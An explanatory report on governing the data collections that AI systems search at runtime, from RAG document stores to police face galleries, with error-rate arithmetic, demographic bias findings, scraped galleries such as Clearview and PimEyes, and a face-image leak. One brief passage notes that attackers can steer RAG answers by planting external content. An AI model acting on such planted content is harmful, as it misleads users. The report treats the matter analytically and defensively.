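# Governing the data collections that AI systems search at runtime

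## What is a reference collection, and how does it differ from training data?

A reference collection is a set of records, such as photographs, documents or web pages, that a deployed AI system searches to produce an output. The system consults these records each time someone uses it. They are stored as ordinary data outside the model's weights, which are the numbers set by training. A face recognition system searches a reference collection of face images, called a gallery. A company chatbot searches the company's manuals, and an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks with software tools) may search the web or notes it saved earlier. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, include plain text, databases, agent memories and graphs of linked facts among such stores.

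The output therefore depends on two things, the model and the records, and different people may control them.

### How the search works

Face recognition and document chatbots run nearly the same search. The system converts every stored item into an embedding, which is a list of numbers, so that similar items get similar lists. It converts each query in a compatible way and finds the stored items with the closest embeddings. A face recognition system then usually reports the items that meet a similarity threshold. A chatbot sends the closest items to a language model, which writes the answer.

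For faces, engineers call the embedding a template and the image they search with a probe. Schroff, Kalenichenko and Philbin (2015), in *FaceNet*, trained a network at Google to turn a face into 128 numbers. They showed it photographs in threes: two of one person (a and p) and one of somebody else (n). Training pushed the network towards satisfying

‖f(a) − f(p)‖² + α < ‖f(a) − f(n)‖²

where f gives the embedding and α is a margin, which they set at 0.2. In words, two pictures of the same person must lie closer together than either lies to a stranger, with some room to spare. All embeddings have length 1, so squared distances run from 0 to 4, and in one illustration a cut-off of 1.1 sorts every pair correctly. Deciding whether two photographs show the same person then takes one distance and one threshold. Finding out who a person is takes a search for the nearest neighbours in a gallery.

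The text version is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a language model answers with retrieved passages placed in its input. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) named the method in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. They split a copy of Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words and computed an embedding for each. A retriever, the component that finds the items closest to a query, scored each passage by the dot product, which multiplies the query's and the passage's embeddings entry by entry and adds up the results. The system joined each of the best passages to the question separately. The language model rated possible answers using each passage, and the system combined the ratings, giving more weight to passages with higher scores.

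Later systems mostly put the best passages into a single prompt. Mu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, describe a common extra step, in which a second model re-sorts the first results before the language model reads them. They also note that operators choose the passage size early, that users never see this choice, and that long passages bury the main point while short ones cut a thought in half. Retrieval doesn't have to use embeddings. Lewis and colleagues also tried an older method that ranks passages by shared words, and it did best on a fact-checking task. A legal definition tied to embeddings would miss such systems.

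### A small example

Suppose embeddings have two numbers instead of hundreds. A reader asks a library's chatbot "How long may I keep a book?", and the system converts the question to (0.8, 0.6). The table shows two collections of three stored items each.

| Collection | Stored item | Embedding | Squared distance from the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Library A | "Loans last three weeks." | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.08 |
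| Library A | "Late books cost 20 cents a day." | (1.0, 0.0) | 0.40 |
| Library A | "The library opens at nine." | (0.0, 1.0) | 0.80 |
| Library B | "Return every item within ten days." | (0.96, 0.28) | 0.13 |
| Library B | "Members may renew once." | (0.28, 0.96) | 0.40 |
| Library B | "The reading room closes at six." | (−0.6, 0.8) | 2.00 |

The first distance is (0.8 − 0.6)² + (0.6 − 0.8)² = 0.08, the smallest for Library A, so the language model receives the sentence about three weeks and answers "three weeks". When the same model is connected to Library B's collection, it answers "ten days" without any retraining.

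The same example applies to face recognition if the rows are faces and the question is the probe. At a threshold of 0.10, gallery A returns one person and gallery B returns nobody. At a looser threshold of 0.30, gallery B also returns someone, who may or may not be the person in the probe. With no threshold, every search returns a name, even when the person in the probe is in neither gallery.

The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) tested the algorithm for the UK Home Office using a gallery of about 180,000 images. Higher scores meant closer likeness. The best match scored between 1,077 and 3,051 when the person was not in the gallery, and the right match scored at least 3,981 when the person was. With a threshold of 3,500, the system therefore made no mistakes on these mostly good photographs. With a threshold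 of 2,010, it returned a false match in 5% of searches for people who were not in the gallery.

Lewis and colleagues swapped the collection that a RAG system searched, without changing the model. They built one index from Wikipedia as it stood in December 2016 and another from December 2018, then asked who held 82 world leadership positions whose holders had changed between those dates. With the matching index, the system correctly named 70% of the 2016 leaders and 68% of the 2018 leaders. With the other year's index, it correctly named 12% and 4%.

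The model's weights also affect the output. When none of the retrieved passages contained the answer to a question from a standard test set, the system was still right 11.8% of the time, helped by clues in the passages or by what the model had learned in training. So controlling the collection gives a great deal of control over the output, but not complete control.

### Training data, fine-tuning and the prompt

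Training data shape a model's weights, but the finished model does not look them up. Schroff and colleagues trained a face recognition network on 100 to 200 million images of about 8 million people. An operator can still enrol someone who appears in none of those images, because enrolment only means computing a template and storing it in the gallery. Conversely, a search cannot name a person whose photograph helped to train the network unless someone has also added that person to the gallery. Resolving a complaint about inclusion in the training data therefore does not resolve one about inclusion in the gallery, or vice versa.

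Fine-tuning is further training, usually on a smaller and more specialised set, and it also changes the model's weights. A single system can be fine-tuned and also use a reference collection. Lewis and colleagues fine-tuned the language model and the part that encodes questions, but did not change the index of passages.

The prompt is what the user types. A reference collection is harder to distinguish from the prompt than from training data, because the model receives retrieved passages in the same input as the user's question. The user writes the question, while the system selects the passages, often without showing them to the user. An uploaded file falls in between. If the system searches the file for relevant parts, the file is a small reference collection and the user is its curator.

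For governance, the most important difference is how reliably data can be removed. Min, Gururangan and colleagues (2023) made an early case in *SILO Language Models* that data are easier to govern when they are kept outside the weights. They trained 1.3-billion-parameter models only on public-domain and permissively licensed text. They put riskier material, such as copyrighted books, news and private emails, in a datastore that the model searched at runtime. Deleting a book from the datastore guarantees that it won't contribute to later predictions. Methods for removing a text's influence from trained weights offer no such guarantee. The Datenschutzkonferenz's *Orientierungshilfe zu datenschutzrechtlichen Besonderheiten generativer KI-Systeme mit RAG-Methode* (2025), guidance from Germany's data protection authorities, draws the same contrast.

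Min and colleagues tested deletion on the seven Harry Potter novels. They measured the model's perplexity on each novel in turn, where lower perplexity means better prediction. The average was 12.9 with the other six novels in the datastore and 16.5 without them, close to the 17.4 the model scored with no datastore. Deleting the six novels therefore removed about four fifths of the datastore's benefit, and the other books in it account for the rest.

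The design sacrifices some quality, and how much depends on how the system uses the datastore. Blending stored continuations into the model's prediction of the next word closed 91% of the gap to a comparable model trained on riskier text. Placing retrieved text in the input, as chatbots do, closed only 27%. Min and colleagues attribute part of the shortfall to their model's poor handling of unfamiliar kinds of text, so a stronger model should lose less. They also say that legal risk remains, because an operator may still need permission to hold a copyrighted work in the datastore and the system can still copy passages out of it.

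The guarantee also holds only if the model wasn't trained on the deleted text. Min and colleagues kept the risky text out of training, which few commercial developers do. If an ordinary chatbot's model has already trained on a web page, deleting the page from the collection doesn't remove anything the model's weights retain from it.

Some engineers are now moving retrieved knowledge back into weights, because searching takes time and storage. *From Lookups to Lessons* (2026) describes an add-on memory that learns from a model with access to retrieved passages, so that the system can reuse the knowledge later without searching. *Mixture-of-Memories* (2026) keeps changeable facts in a separate written store, because adding or revising a fact in a trained memory requires retraining or rebuilding that memory. A deletion rule has to cover anything trained on the deleted record as well as the searchable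 collection, because a trained memory may still hold a copy.

### Three kinds of collection

Collections differ in who chose their contents, and this decides which rules can work.

In a closed collection, such as police custody photographs or a firm's staff handbook, the operator picks each record or at least each source. Someone can explain why a record is there and remove it, so a rule can require a reason for each entry, an expiry date, and a named person who corrects mistakes.

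A mass-scraped collection comes from untargeted scraping, the automatic copying of as much material as possible with no particular person or group in view. The best-known case is the face gallery of the US company Clearview AI. The operator holds the records and can delete any of them, but it never decided individually whether to include each one, so it has no individual reasons to give. The people concerned usually do not know that they are in the collection. Rules for such collections have to govern the copying itself or require the operator to find and remove people who object. Even after a removal, the next round of scraping can bring the same picture back unless the operator keeps something to recognise it by.

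The third kind is a live source, most importantly the open web, which nobody curates for the system. The operator cannot correct or delete a false page, and the page may change from one search to the next. The operator can still limit which sites the system reads and keep a copy of what it read.

Real systems mix these kinds or turn one into another. Volunteers write Wikipedia for human readers and change it constantly, but Lewis and colleagues worked from a frozen copy. The copy was stable, and they could inspect and edit it, but it also went out of date. The 4% score came from using a 2016 copy to answer questions about 2018.

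### Why the rules have to reach beyond the model

A developer can test a model before release, but the reference collection may not exist yet, and its contents can change daily once the system is running. Often the developer never sees them. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2021), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2*, part of a test series run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, note that customers very often run face recognition algorithms on images the developer cannot access. The main exception is a cloud service to which the customer uploads its pictures. The institute withholds its test images from developers partly to imitate this lack of access.

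EU law separates the provider, which supplies an AI system, from the deployer, which uses it. Usually only the deployer knows what is in a closed collection, so a provider cannot carry out duties about its contents if they fall on the provider alone. Outsiders can also influence a RAG system's answers. Xu and colleagues stress that an attacker can do this through external content, without changing the model or the prompt that the user sees.

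Rules can act at four points.

The first is admission, which covers what records may enter, from which sources, on whose authority and for how long. It also includes correction and deletion, since these determine what may stay. For a live source, admission is only a list of permitted or forbidden sites.

Access rules determine who may search a collection and which parts each person may search. A hospital can let a chatbot retrieve a patient's file for the treating doctor but not for the billing office. The operator can't attach such permissions to individual facts that a model has learned and stored in its weights.

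Limits on use apply after the search. Grother and colleagues separate investigations, in which people review long lists of candidates and the threshold is effectively zero, from automatic identification, in which people seldom check the result and the threshold must be high. Both can use the same gallery and algorithm. A weak match may be acceptable as a lead for a detective but not as grounds for stopping someone at a door. Security research offers little help here. Xu and colleagues set out four layers of defence, which cover the integrity of the store, the retrieval step, the model's handling of retrieved text, and access control, but none of them prevents an authorised operator from searching properly and then misusing the answer.

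A provenance record shows where an item came from, who added it, when, and whether it has changed. A search log shows who searched, what they searched for, and which items came back. Because a collection's contents change, an investigator who wants to explain an answer from last March needs to know what the collection held then. If the answer drew on a live source, the system must have saved the page when it read it. Search logs need their own protection, because a log of face searches, for example, identifies people someone was looking for.

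## How does the choice of gallery change the errors of facial recognition?

A search of a face gallery can fail in two ways. The false positive identification rate (FPIR) is the share of searches for people not in the gallery that still return a match. The false negative identification rate (FNIR) is the share of searches for people in the gallery that fail to return them. An operator can change both rates by changing the gallery, without changing the algorithm.

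The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs the best-known public tests. To measure FPIR, it searches a gallery using photographs of people who are not in it and counts the searches that return any candidate at or above the threshold. To measure FNIR, it uses photographs of people who are in the gallery and counts the searches in which the right person does not reach the threshold. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) notes that similarity scores are not probabilities. Developers choose their own scales, some from 0 to 1 and others from 300 to 10,000, so a score of 0.9 does not mean a 90% chance that two photographs show the same person.

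### Searches with and without a threshold

A watchlist camera needs a high similarity threshold, whereas a detective usually reviews a ranked list with no threshold. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019) notes that such a list always contains somebody, even when the person searched for is not in the gallery, so its false positive identification rate (FPIR) is 100%. If a supplier calls such a search 99.9% accurate, the figure can only describe searches for people who are in the gallery.

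The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) shows the trade-off for Cognitec FaceVACS-DBScan 5.5, the face search software used in the UK's Police National Database. The laboratory searched a gallery of about 180,000 images 3,513 times for people who were in it and 3,914 times for people who were not.

| Threshold | FNIR | FPIR |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 8.1% | 0.0% |
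| 0.85 | 2.6% | 0.2% |
| 0.80 | 1.0% | 2.7% |
| 0.75 | 0.5% | 13.1% |
| 0.70 | 0.2% | 32.6% |
| None, top candidate only | 0.09% | 100% |

An operator could truthfully advertise the figures in any row of this table. The last row looks best to a buyer who asks only how often the system finds people.

### What happens as the gallery grows

Suppose that one comparison between photographs of two different people has a probability f of reaching the threshold. Engineers call f the false match rate. The comparison correctly finds no match with probability 1 − f. If the gallery holds N photographs and the comparisons are independent, all N of them come out correctly with probability (1 − f)^N, and so

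FPIR = 1 − (1 − f)^N

With f at one in a million, the formula gives these rates:

| Faces in the gallery | FPIR |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 1.0% |
| 100,000 | 9.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 63% |
| 12,000,000 | over 99.99% |

When the false positive identification rate (FPIR) is low, it is almost exactly N × f, the gallery size times the false match rate of a single comparison, so doubling the gallery doubles the false positives. FPIR levels off as the gallery grows further because a search that returns five wrong people counts as only one false positive. Keeping FPIR at 0.1% in a gallery of 12 million requires an f of about one in 12 billion. Algorithms from 2018 already came close. NIST searched 26.1 million photographs 331,254 times for people who were not in the gallery, and calculated that an FPIR of 0.25% corresponded to a false match rate of about one in 10 billion.

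Misses increase far more slowly than false matches as the gallery grows. Adding a stranger causes a miss only if the stranger scores higher than the enrolled person's own photograph, which is rare. With no threshold, one of the best algorithms in NIST's 2019 report failed to rank the right person first in 0.26% of searches among 640,000 people and 0.31% among 12 million. NIST fitted the curve aN^b, where N is the gallery size and b is around 0.06, so doubling the gallery raises the miss rate by about 4%.

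That holds only while the threshold stays at zero. An operator who raises it to limit false positives in a large gallery will miss more people. One NIST comparison used a gallery of 12 million people and thresholds at which 0.1% of searches for people outside the gallery returned a false match (an FPIR of 0.1%). The most accurate algorithm missed 7.9% of those enrolled, and all but two of the leading algorithms missed more than 10%.

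Gallery size also matters for street cameras. *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study* (Mansfield, 2023) tested the NEC NeoFace system that London's Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police used. Volunteers walked past police cameras at five deployments in London and Cardiff in the summer of 2022, and the National Physical Laboratory later ran the video against a watchlist of 178,000 custody photographs. At the default threshold of 0.60, the system recognised volunteers who were on the watchlist in 89% of their walks and raised a false alert in 0.30% of walks by volunteers who were not.

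No British force was using a live watchlist nearly that long, so Mansfield scaled the result down in proportion to the list's length. The expected rate was a false alert for about one passer-by in 6,000 with 10,000 faces on the list, and one in 60,000 with 1,000 faces. Mansfield calculated both figures by assuming that FPIR is proportional to N, so they cannot confirm that assumption, although people often quote them as measurements.

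Even a false alert rate of one in 6,000 matters in a crowd. If 30,000 people walk past and five of them are on the list, the system should raise about five false alerts and four or five correct ones. An officer who acts on an alert then has roughly even odds of stopping the wrong person, despite the low error rate.

### Where the formula fails

The formula uses the same f for everyone, but some people have more look-alikes than others. If one person in ten had a common face, with a false match rate of one in 100,000, and nobody else ever matched a stranger, the average would still be one in a million. The FPIR in a gallery of 1,000 would still be 0.1%. In a gallery of a million, it would be 10% instead of 63%, because nearly every search for a person with a common face would return a false match and no other search would.

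So the formula can overstate the total number of errors in a large gallery without showing that the errors repeatedly affect the same people. The London and Cardiff data suggest this: the twelve false alerts at a threshold of 0.60 came from only seven volunteers, and both remaining false alerts at 0.62 came from one person.

Close relatives in the gallery are an extreme case of the false-positive problem. NIST enrolled one of each pair of twins among 640,000 other people and searched with photographs of the other twin. Identical twins very often scored above a threshold set to allow false positives in only one search in a thousand, as did many fraternal twins of the same sex. A national gallery is likely to contain many twins. *Face Recognition* (Grother, 2026), a talk by the head of NIST's face tests, reports that twins and other multiples made up 3.2% of US births in 2022.

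Some apparent false positives come from filing errors. If a police force has recorded one man under two names, a correct match between his photos can be counted as a false positive.

The arithmetic also assumes that the system compares the probe with every record, which many fast systems don't do. One algorithm in NIST's 2019 report searched 12 million templates in 850 microseconds on a single processor core, which is too short for 12 million separate comparisons. Some developers also adjust similarity scores to the size of the gallery, so that a fixed threshold gives a roughly constant FPIR. Buyers of these systems have to measure FPIR at the gallery size they will use.

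### How accurate the best algorithms have become

In NIST's 2010 test, the best algorithm ranked the right person first in about 92% of searches of 1.6 million records. By 2018 the best miss rates had fallen about a hundredfold, mostly because developers had switched to deep neural networks. Biometric Update's *Facial recognition algorithms hit new accuracy highs in latest NIST test* reported a result of 99.88% for the French company Idemia on custody photographs in a gallery of 12 million. In July 2024, ID Tech's *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* reported that an NEC algorithm had a miss rate of 0.15% at a false positive identification rate of 0.1%. NIST tests several kinds of photograph and several gallery sizes, so these figures can't be read as a single trend.

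IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced that in the latest round of testing, in August 2026, it ranked first in every custody-photograph category, including the gallery of 12 million, and made more than 40% fewer errors on border photographs than its 2025 entry. The announcement gives rankings but not error rates, so a buyer cannot use it to work out how many people the system would wrongly return from a particular gallery.

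Grother demonstrated progress more vividly by adding a 2004 portrait of himself to a gallery of 12 million other people and searching it with pictures taken over the following years. The 2026 algorithms ranked the portrait first, with high scores, when given a picture of his face turned 90 degrees from the camera and a driving licence photograph taken 17 years after the portrait. Most of them still failed on a few pictures.

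These results describe the algorithm under good conditions. NIST advises operators to add the share of unusable records in their own galleries to every published miss rate, because real galleries contain rotated pictures, photographs of two people, and faces printed on T-shirts.

### Who is in the gallery

False matches mostly happen between people of the same sex, similar age and similar ethnic background, so a person runs a higher risk of a false match in a gallery that contains many people of the same group. For example, a gallery might hold 90,000 people from group A and 10,000 from group B. If the false match rate is one in a million within each group and zero between them, the false positive identification rate (FPIR) is 8.6% for a probe from group A and 1.0% for one from group B, even though the algorithm treats the two groups identically.

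Researchers call the effect of a gallery's demographic make-up on error rates the watchlist imbalance effect. In *The Watchlist Imbalance Effect in Biometric Face Identification*, Drozdowski, Rathgeb and Busch (2021) estimated this effect from one-to-one match rates and the gallery's make-up, and compared the estimates with searches of galleries containing different proportions of men and women. The proportions strongly affected the gap in error rates between men and women, even where one-to-one comparisons showed only a modest gap.

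Real systems usually combine an unbalanced gallery with an algorithm that is worse at telling people apart in some groups than in others. NIST's demographic test uses a gallery of about 350,000 people, with nearly nine times as many East Asian women as West African women. In one result NIST highlights, the false positive identification rate (FPIR) was about 200 times as high for East Asian women as for eastern European women. The gallery held 3.4 times as many East Asian women as eastern European women. If false matches stay within groups, this imbalance accounts for a factor of 3.4 and the algorithm for the remaining factor of about 60.

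The same correction increases the disparity for West African women. NIST reports that their false positive identification rate (FPIR) is 19 times that of eastern European women, although the gallery held fewer than half as many West African women. Per enrolled person, the gap is closer to 50-fold. If the gallery had held equal numbers, this disparity would have looked larger and the East Asian one smaller. NIST therefore says that these rates do not apply to other galleries, though they still help a buyer compare algorithms on this one.

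Mansfield did a similar calculation for two imaginary police watchlists, scaling each group's false matches to the arrest statistics of the Metropolitan Police and of South Wales Police. At a loose threshold of 0.56, the London list of 10,000 gave an expected false alert for one Black woman in 920 and one white man in 5,800. On the South Wales list of 1,000, white men had the highest rate, at one in 32,000, while the rate for Black women was below one in 100,000. The South Wales list was a tenth as long, but the rate was more than a hundred times lower for Black women and less than six times lower for white men. The exact ratios deserve little weight because they are based on small counts. Still, the reversal shows why a fairness test on one watchlist can't establish that the system is fair on another.

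On the street, with the full 178,000 photographs and the same loose threshold, 22 of the 33 volunteers who set off false alerts were Black, although Black volunteers made 29% of the walks. At thresholds of 0.60 and above, there were too few errors to establish any difference between groups. Mansfield therefore recommended a threshold of 0.60 or higher.

The 2025 test of the Police National Database software used a deliberately balanced gallery, with about 30,000 custody photographs from each of six groups. Unequal numbers of photographs therefore cannot explain the remaining differences between the groups.

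| Group | FPIR at 0.80 | FPIR at 0.70 | FNIR at 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black women | 9.9% | 71.6% | 9.9% |
| Black men | 0.4% | 26.8% | 17.0% |
| Asian women | 3.0% | 48.0% | 3.1% |
| Asian men | 5.3% | 38.6% | 1.0% |
| White women | 0.1% | 14.9% | 7.9% |
| White men | 0.0% | 8.4% | 9.5% |

By ethnic group alone, the false positive identification rate (FPIR) at a threshold of 0.80 was 5.5% for Black people, 4.0% for Asian people and 0.04% for white people. It was also higher for people under 42 than for older people. Raising the threshold to 0.90 eliminated false positives, but the system then missed 13% of Black people, 9% of white people and 2% of Asian people. The National Physical Laboratory tested only about 400 volunteers, 60 of them Black women, so the estimate of 9.9% for Black women has a standard error of 2.6 percentage points. The difference in FPIR between white people and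 the other two groups is far too large to be due to chance.

In a search after a crime, the person harmed by a false match is usually someone in the gallery, who becomes a possible suspect. The laboratory therefore also counted who appeared as the top wrong candidate. With equal numbers of probes from each group and a threshold of 0.70, Black women made up 37% of these candidates and white men 4%. When the laboratory reweighted the probes to match UK arrest figures, the shares became 9% and 29%. The mix of people police search for can therefore affect who is wrongly matched more than the algorithm's bias does, but reweighting does not reduce the risk in any single search for a Black woman.

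The real database holds more than 19 million custody photographs (Wilding and Boffey, *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*), about a hundred times as many as the test gallery. If the formula held, an FPIR of 0.2% among 180,000 photographs would become about 19% among 19 million. The true figure is probably lower, because false matches cluster on people with common faces, but a threshold that looks safe in the test could still produce many false candidates in use.

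Wilding and Boffey also reported that police forces successfully lobbied to use a system they knew was biased, after complaining that a more accurate version gave them fewer potential suspects. Some of that drop was presumably intended, since a stricter search returns fewer wrong people. But it also misses some of the right ones, which directly hampered the forces' investigations.

The software was old. According to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*, the current version was 5.9, and Cognitec said that upgrades since 5.5 had greatly reduced the bias. The government has chosen the Idemia algorithm for a new national service. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the laboratory's test says that this algorithm can search with high accuracy at settings where its performance does not vary significantly between groups. The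 police decide whether the service uses those settings.

### Old and poor photographs

As people age, their faces match their enrolled photographs less closely. NIST enrolled the earliest photograph of each of 3.1 million adults and searched with 10.3 million later ones. With no threshold, a Microsoft algorithm failed to rank the right person first in 0.3% of searches when the photographs were up to two years apart and in 1.6% when they were 14 to 18 years apart. With the threshold set for a false positive identification rate (FPIR) of 0.1%, its misses rose from 2.7% to 25.9% between the same two intervals. In most of these misses, the right photograph still ranked first but scored below the threshold. At the same FPIR, an NEC algorithm's misses rose only from 0.7% to 2.7%, so the choice of supplier can affect the miss rate more than a decade of ageing does.

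An operator can slow the effects of ageing by replacing old photographs, as countries do when they reissue passports, or by keeping several pictures of each person. In NIST's tests, keeping several pictures cut misses by up to half, although some algorithms then produced more false positives. British tests provide little evidence about ageing because Mansfield photographed and filmed the volunteers within a day or two.

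Poor probe images similarly increase errors. Another Microsoft algorithm failed to rank the right person first in 0.3% of searches with custody photographs and in 3.3% with uncontrolled pictures from the internet. At an FPIR of 1%, the miss rates were 1.2% and 34.4%. Crowds can also degrade probe images. The London and Cardiff cameras recognised 91% of enrolled volunteers when the street was quiet and 85% when it was busy, mainly because taller people hid shorter ones.

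Grother showed that poor images can cause false matches as well as misses, so a high score is less convincing when the picture is blurred. A face only 32 by 24 pixels can score highly against a stranger's, and false matches also become more common as the head turns away from the camera. In stills from a shop's security camera, the face is often both small and turned away.

### When the culprit is not in the gallery

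Grother told the 2026 audience that a face search succeeds every time if the algorithm is recent and among the best, the stored picture is not too old, the probe is of reasonable quality and free of manipulation, and the person is in the gallery. A detective can check the other conditions, at least roughly, but cannot know whether the person is in the gallery before the case is solved.

Suppose detectives run 100 searches without a threshold, and 40 of the culprits are in the gallery. An excellent algorithm will rank nearly all of those 40 first. In each of the other 60 searches, the top candidate is an innocent person. So 60% of the algorithm's top candidates are wrong, even though it is more than 99% accurate by the usual measure.

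A larger gallery makes the wrong candidate more convincing. The search has more faces to choose from, so an innocent person ranked first will look more like the culprit. The officer who reviews the result, and any witness who later sees the photograph, are then judging a face that the system selected for its likeness, so their agreement adds much less evidence than it seems to. Human review is the main safeguard in British police searches, and it is weakest when a large gallery produces a close lookalike.

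Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in January 2020 for stealing watches from a shop. A facial recognition search using a still from the shop's security video had returned Williams's old driving licence photograph. Williams was not the thief and sued the city. In New Jersey, police arrested Nijeer Parks in 2019 after a search using the photograph on a fake driving licence that a shoplifting suspect had left behind. Parks spent ten days in jail before the case collapsed. John General and Jon Sarlin reported Parks's case for CNN in 2021.

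Bhatta, Dhakal and colleagues (2025) cite both cases in *Are You In or Out (of gallery)?* and attribute such arrests to searches for people who were not in the gallery. The cases alone don't establish that cause. If the probe image is blurred, a look-alike can rank above a culprit who is in the gallery, and no one can tell the two explanations apart until the culprit is identified. Either way, the police treated a lead as an identification. Whether a defendant can find out how the search went depends on disclosure rules.

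### Predicting whether the person is in the gallery

Bhatta and colleagues proposed using the top candidate's other photographs to estimate whether the candidate is the person in the probe. If the candidate is the right person, those photographs should also rank near the top. If the candidate is a stranger who ranked first because of a similar expression, beard or lighting, the stranger's other photographs should rank much lower.

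For each probe image, researchers ran one search with other photographs of that person in the gallery and one without. They recorded the ranks of three further photographs of the top-ranked person, then trained a small neural network to use those ranks to predict whether the person in the probe was in the gallery. They drew each gallery from people of the same sex and racial group as the person in the probe, because documented false arrests have involved such matches.

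With AdaFace, a modern face recognition model, the method correctly classified 97.7% of searches for African-American men when the photographs were good, 97.4% when the researchers blurred the probes, and 93.3% when they shrank the probes to 28 by 28 pixels. A conventional threshold on the top score correctly classified 71.4% with the good photographs. The best rival method in that test, which combines a person's photographs into one template, correctly classified 87.1% to 93.5%, depending on the probe's quality. Accuracy differed only slightly between demographic groups and depended much more on the underlying model. With FaceNet, the 2015 network, the method did no better than chance on some of the shrunken probes.

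The comparison with the threshold makes the new method look somewhat better than it is. Bhatta and colleagues set the threshold at a false positive rate of one in 10,000, which is strict enough to reject many people who are in the gallery. Half of the test searches were for such people, so these rejections added heavily to the threshold's error rate. The classifier's error rate of 2.3% would be high for a watchlist camera. If it made errors equally often on people in the gallery and people absent from it, it would accept about one absent person in 44. That would still be a great improvement for a detective's list, where every search now returns somebody.

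The method needs at least two photographs of the top candidate, and the main experiments used four. The National Physical Laboratory's test gallery included about 180,000 custody photographs of 116,000 people, so at least 45% of those people had only one photograph and at most 18% had four. Driving licence galleries may have no more photographs per person.

The largest experimental gallery had roughly 18,000 photographs, compared with 19 million in the Police National Database. In a much larger gallery, more photographs of strangers would rank between a person's own, so an operator would have to retrain the classifier on a gallery of that size. The researchers also trained a separate classifier for each demographic group and each kind of image damage, and they simulated most of the damage. A police force would have to know which classifier to apply to a real still that is dark, blurred and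 taken from above.

The method would probably also fail with close relatives, though Bhatta and colleagues did not test this. It works because a chance resemblance in one photograph disappears in the next, but a twin resembles the culprit in all of them. For now, the prediction could serve as a warning that a candidate is probably wrong. Police would still need independent evidence before making an arrest, even if the result was reassuring.

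## How were the scraped face galleries built, and what have regulators and courts done?

A police force usually adds a face to its gallery after an arrest, whereas Clearview AI, a New York company, collects faces from photographs on public websites, including social media. Its crawler, a program that follows links from page to page, copies the photographs, and Clearview computes a template for each face. When a customer uploads a probe, the system returns the photographs that most closely resemble it, with links to the pages where the crawler found them.

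The Seventh Circuit, the US federal appeals court in Chicago, noted in *In re* (2026) that these pages can reveal someone's identity, relationships, politics and religion.

If a friend posts a holiday picture of someone, that person can end up in Clearview's gallery without ever joining a website. Clearview keeps its own copy, so taking the original down later doesn't remove it from the gallery.

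Clearview AI's gallery held about 3 billion photographs when the New York Times exposed the company in January 2020. By October 2021 its chief executive was claiming more than 10 billion, according to the IAPP's *Clearview AI says 'deblur,' 'mask removal' tools aid police surveillance*. The figure was more than 50 billion in a $9.2 million contract with the US immigration agency ICE in September 2025, recorded in the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *Reported*. ID Tech Wire's *Clearview AI* gives more than 60 billion for a border agency's agreement in February 2026, and Biometric Update's *Clearview AI* now gives more than 70 billion.

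These figures come from the company and its contracts, and they are counts of photographs, not people. If they are right, the gallery has grown sevenfold since October 2021. For most of that time, regulators in several countries were ordering Clearview to stop collecting their residents' photographs.

Clearview also spent nearly a million dollars trying to buy 690 million arrest records and 390 million arrest photographs, according to court records cited in 404 Media's *Facial Recognition Company Clearview Attempted to Buy Social Security Numbers and Mugshots*. An arrest photograph can affect someone for life, even if they were never charged.

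### From a matched face to a profile

A Clearview search returns a set of links that an investigator has to read. In September 2026 the company was testing InquiryIQ, a prototype that does much of this reading. Kimery (2026) described it as automated research on a person's online identity, background and associates in *Clearview AI prototype points to next phase of facial recognition*. Starting from a face match, an AI agent searches the web for aliases, employers, addresses and social media accounts, according to Gulf News' *Clearview tests tool that can find possible addresses, employers, aliases, social accounts*, which relays a WIRED report.

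Clearview says it has not released the tool to police and that people would have to verify the results. It also argues that automation could leave a clearer record of how an investigator found each fact, which is an advantage if the system saves the pages it read. Critics reply that the effort of searching by hand used to limit how many people an investigator could look into.

Human verification can miss a wrong face match when an agent has gone on to research the look-alike. The employer, address and list of friends may all be correct but belong to the wrong person. An investigator who checks each fact will find it accurate, and the profile will look more convincing than the match it depends on. Something similar can happen without an agent. In one case that ID Tech Wire describes, some search results showed a different man and his family, and internal Homeland Security databases then linked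 those pictures to the person under investigation.

### Face search for the public

Only government agencies and their contractors can now search Clearview's gallery. PimEyes, a service that began in Poland in 2017, offers a similar search to anyone who pays. The journalist Kashmir Hill tested it for the New York Times in 2022 on a dozen colleagues, with their consent. It found photographs of all of them, including some they had never seen. PimEyes says it leaves out social media, so its results come from places such as news sites, blogs and wedding photographers' pages.

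Services of this kind tell customers to search only for themselves. In Fortune's *After Clearview, more bad actors in A.I. facial recognition might show up* (2021), one such company defended its product as a way for people to find their own pictures and protect themselves against scammers and identity thieves. Its price list suggested that people might have to pay $80 a month to keep their images out of the results. The rule is hard to enforce because a stalker can upload a stranger's photograph as easily as their own.

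Clearview and PimEyes therefore create different risks from similar collections. Anyone with a photograph and a credit card can misuse PimEyes, while misusing Clearview takes an official with an account, whose employer can at least examine the search log.

The photos that users upload as probes need protection too. In August 2026 the security researcher Jeremiah Fowler reported finding 9,042,977 image files from ClarityCheck, a US-registered people-search service, in cloud storage that anyone could open without a password. Adlam points out in *ClarityCheck Left 9 Million Face-Image Files Exposed* that the files appear to be pictures users had uploaded for searches, along with cropped and resized copies. Because of the copies, the leak involved fewer than nine million people, though nobody outside the company knows how many. Many of them had probably never used the service, because somebody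 else had uploaded their face to identify them.

ClarityCheck disputed that the files were publicly exposed, since opening them required an unlisted web address, but Fowler had found that address in the code of the company's website. Arntz (2026), in *9 million images of people's faces exposed by reverse lookup service*, reports that ClarityCheck closed off access to the files only after WIRED contacted it in July, despite earlier warnings from Fowler. The Next Web's *A "private and secure" face-search tool left 9 million photos exposed* notes that some files also looked older than 14 days, the longest the company had promised to keep uploads. Nobody has shown that criminals copied the files.

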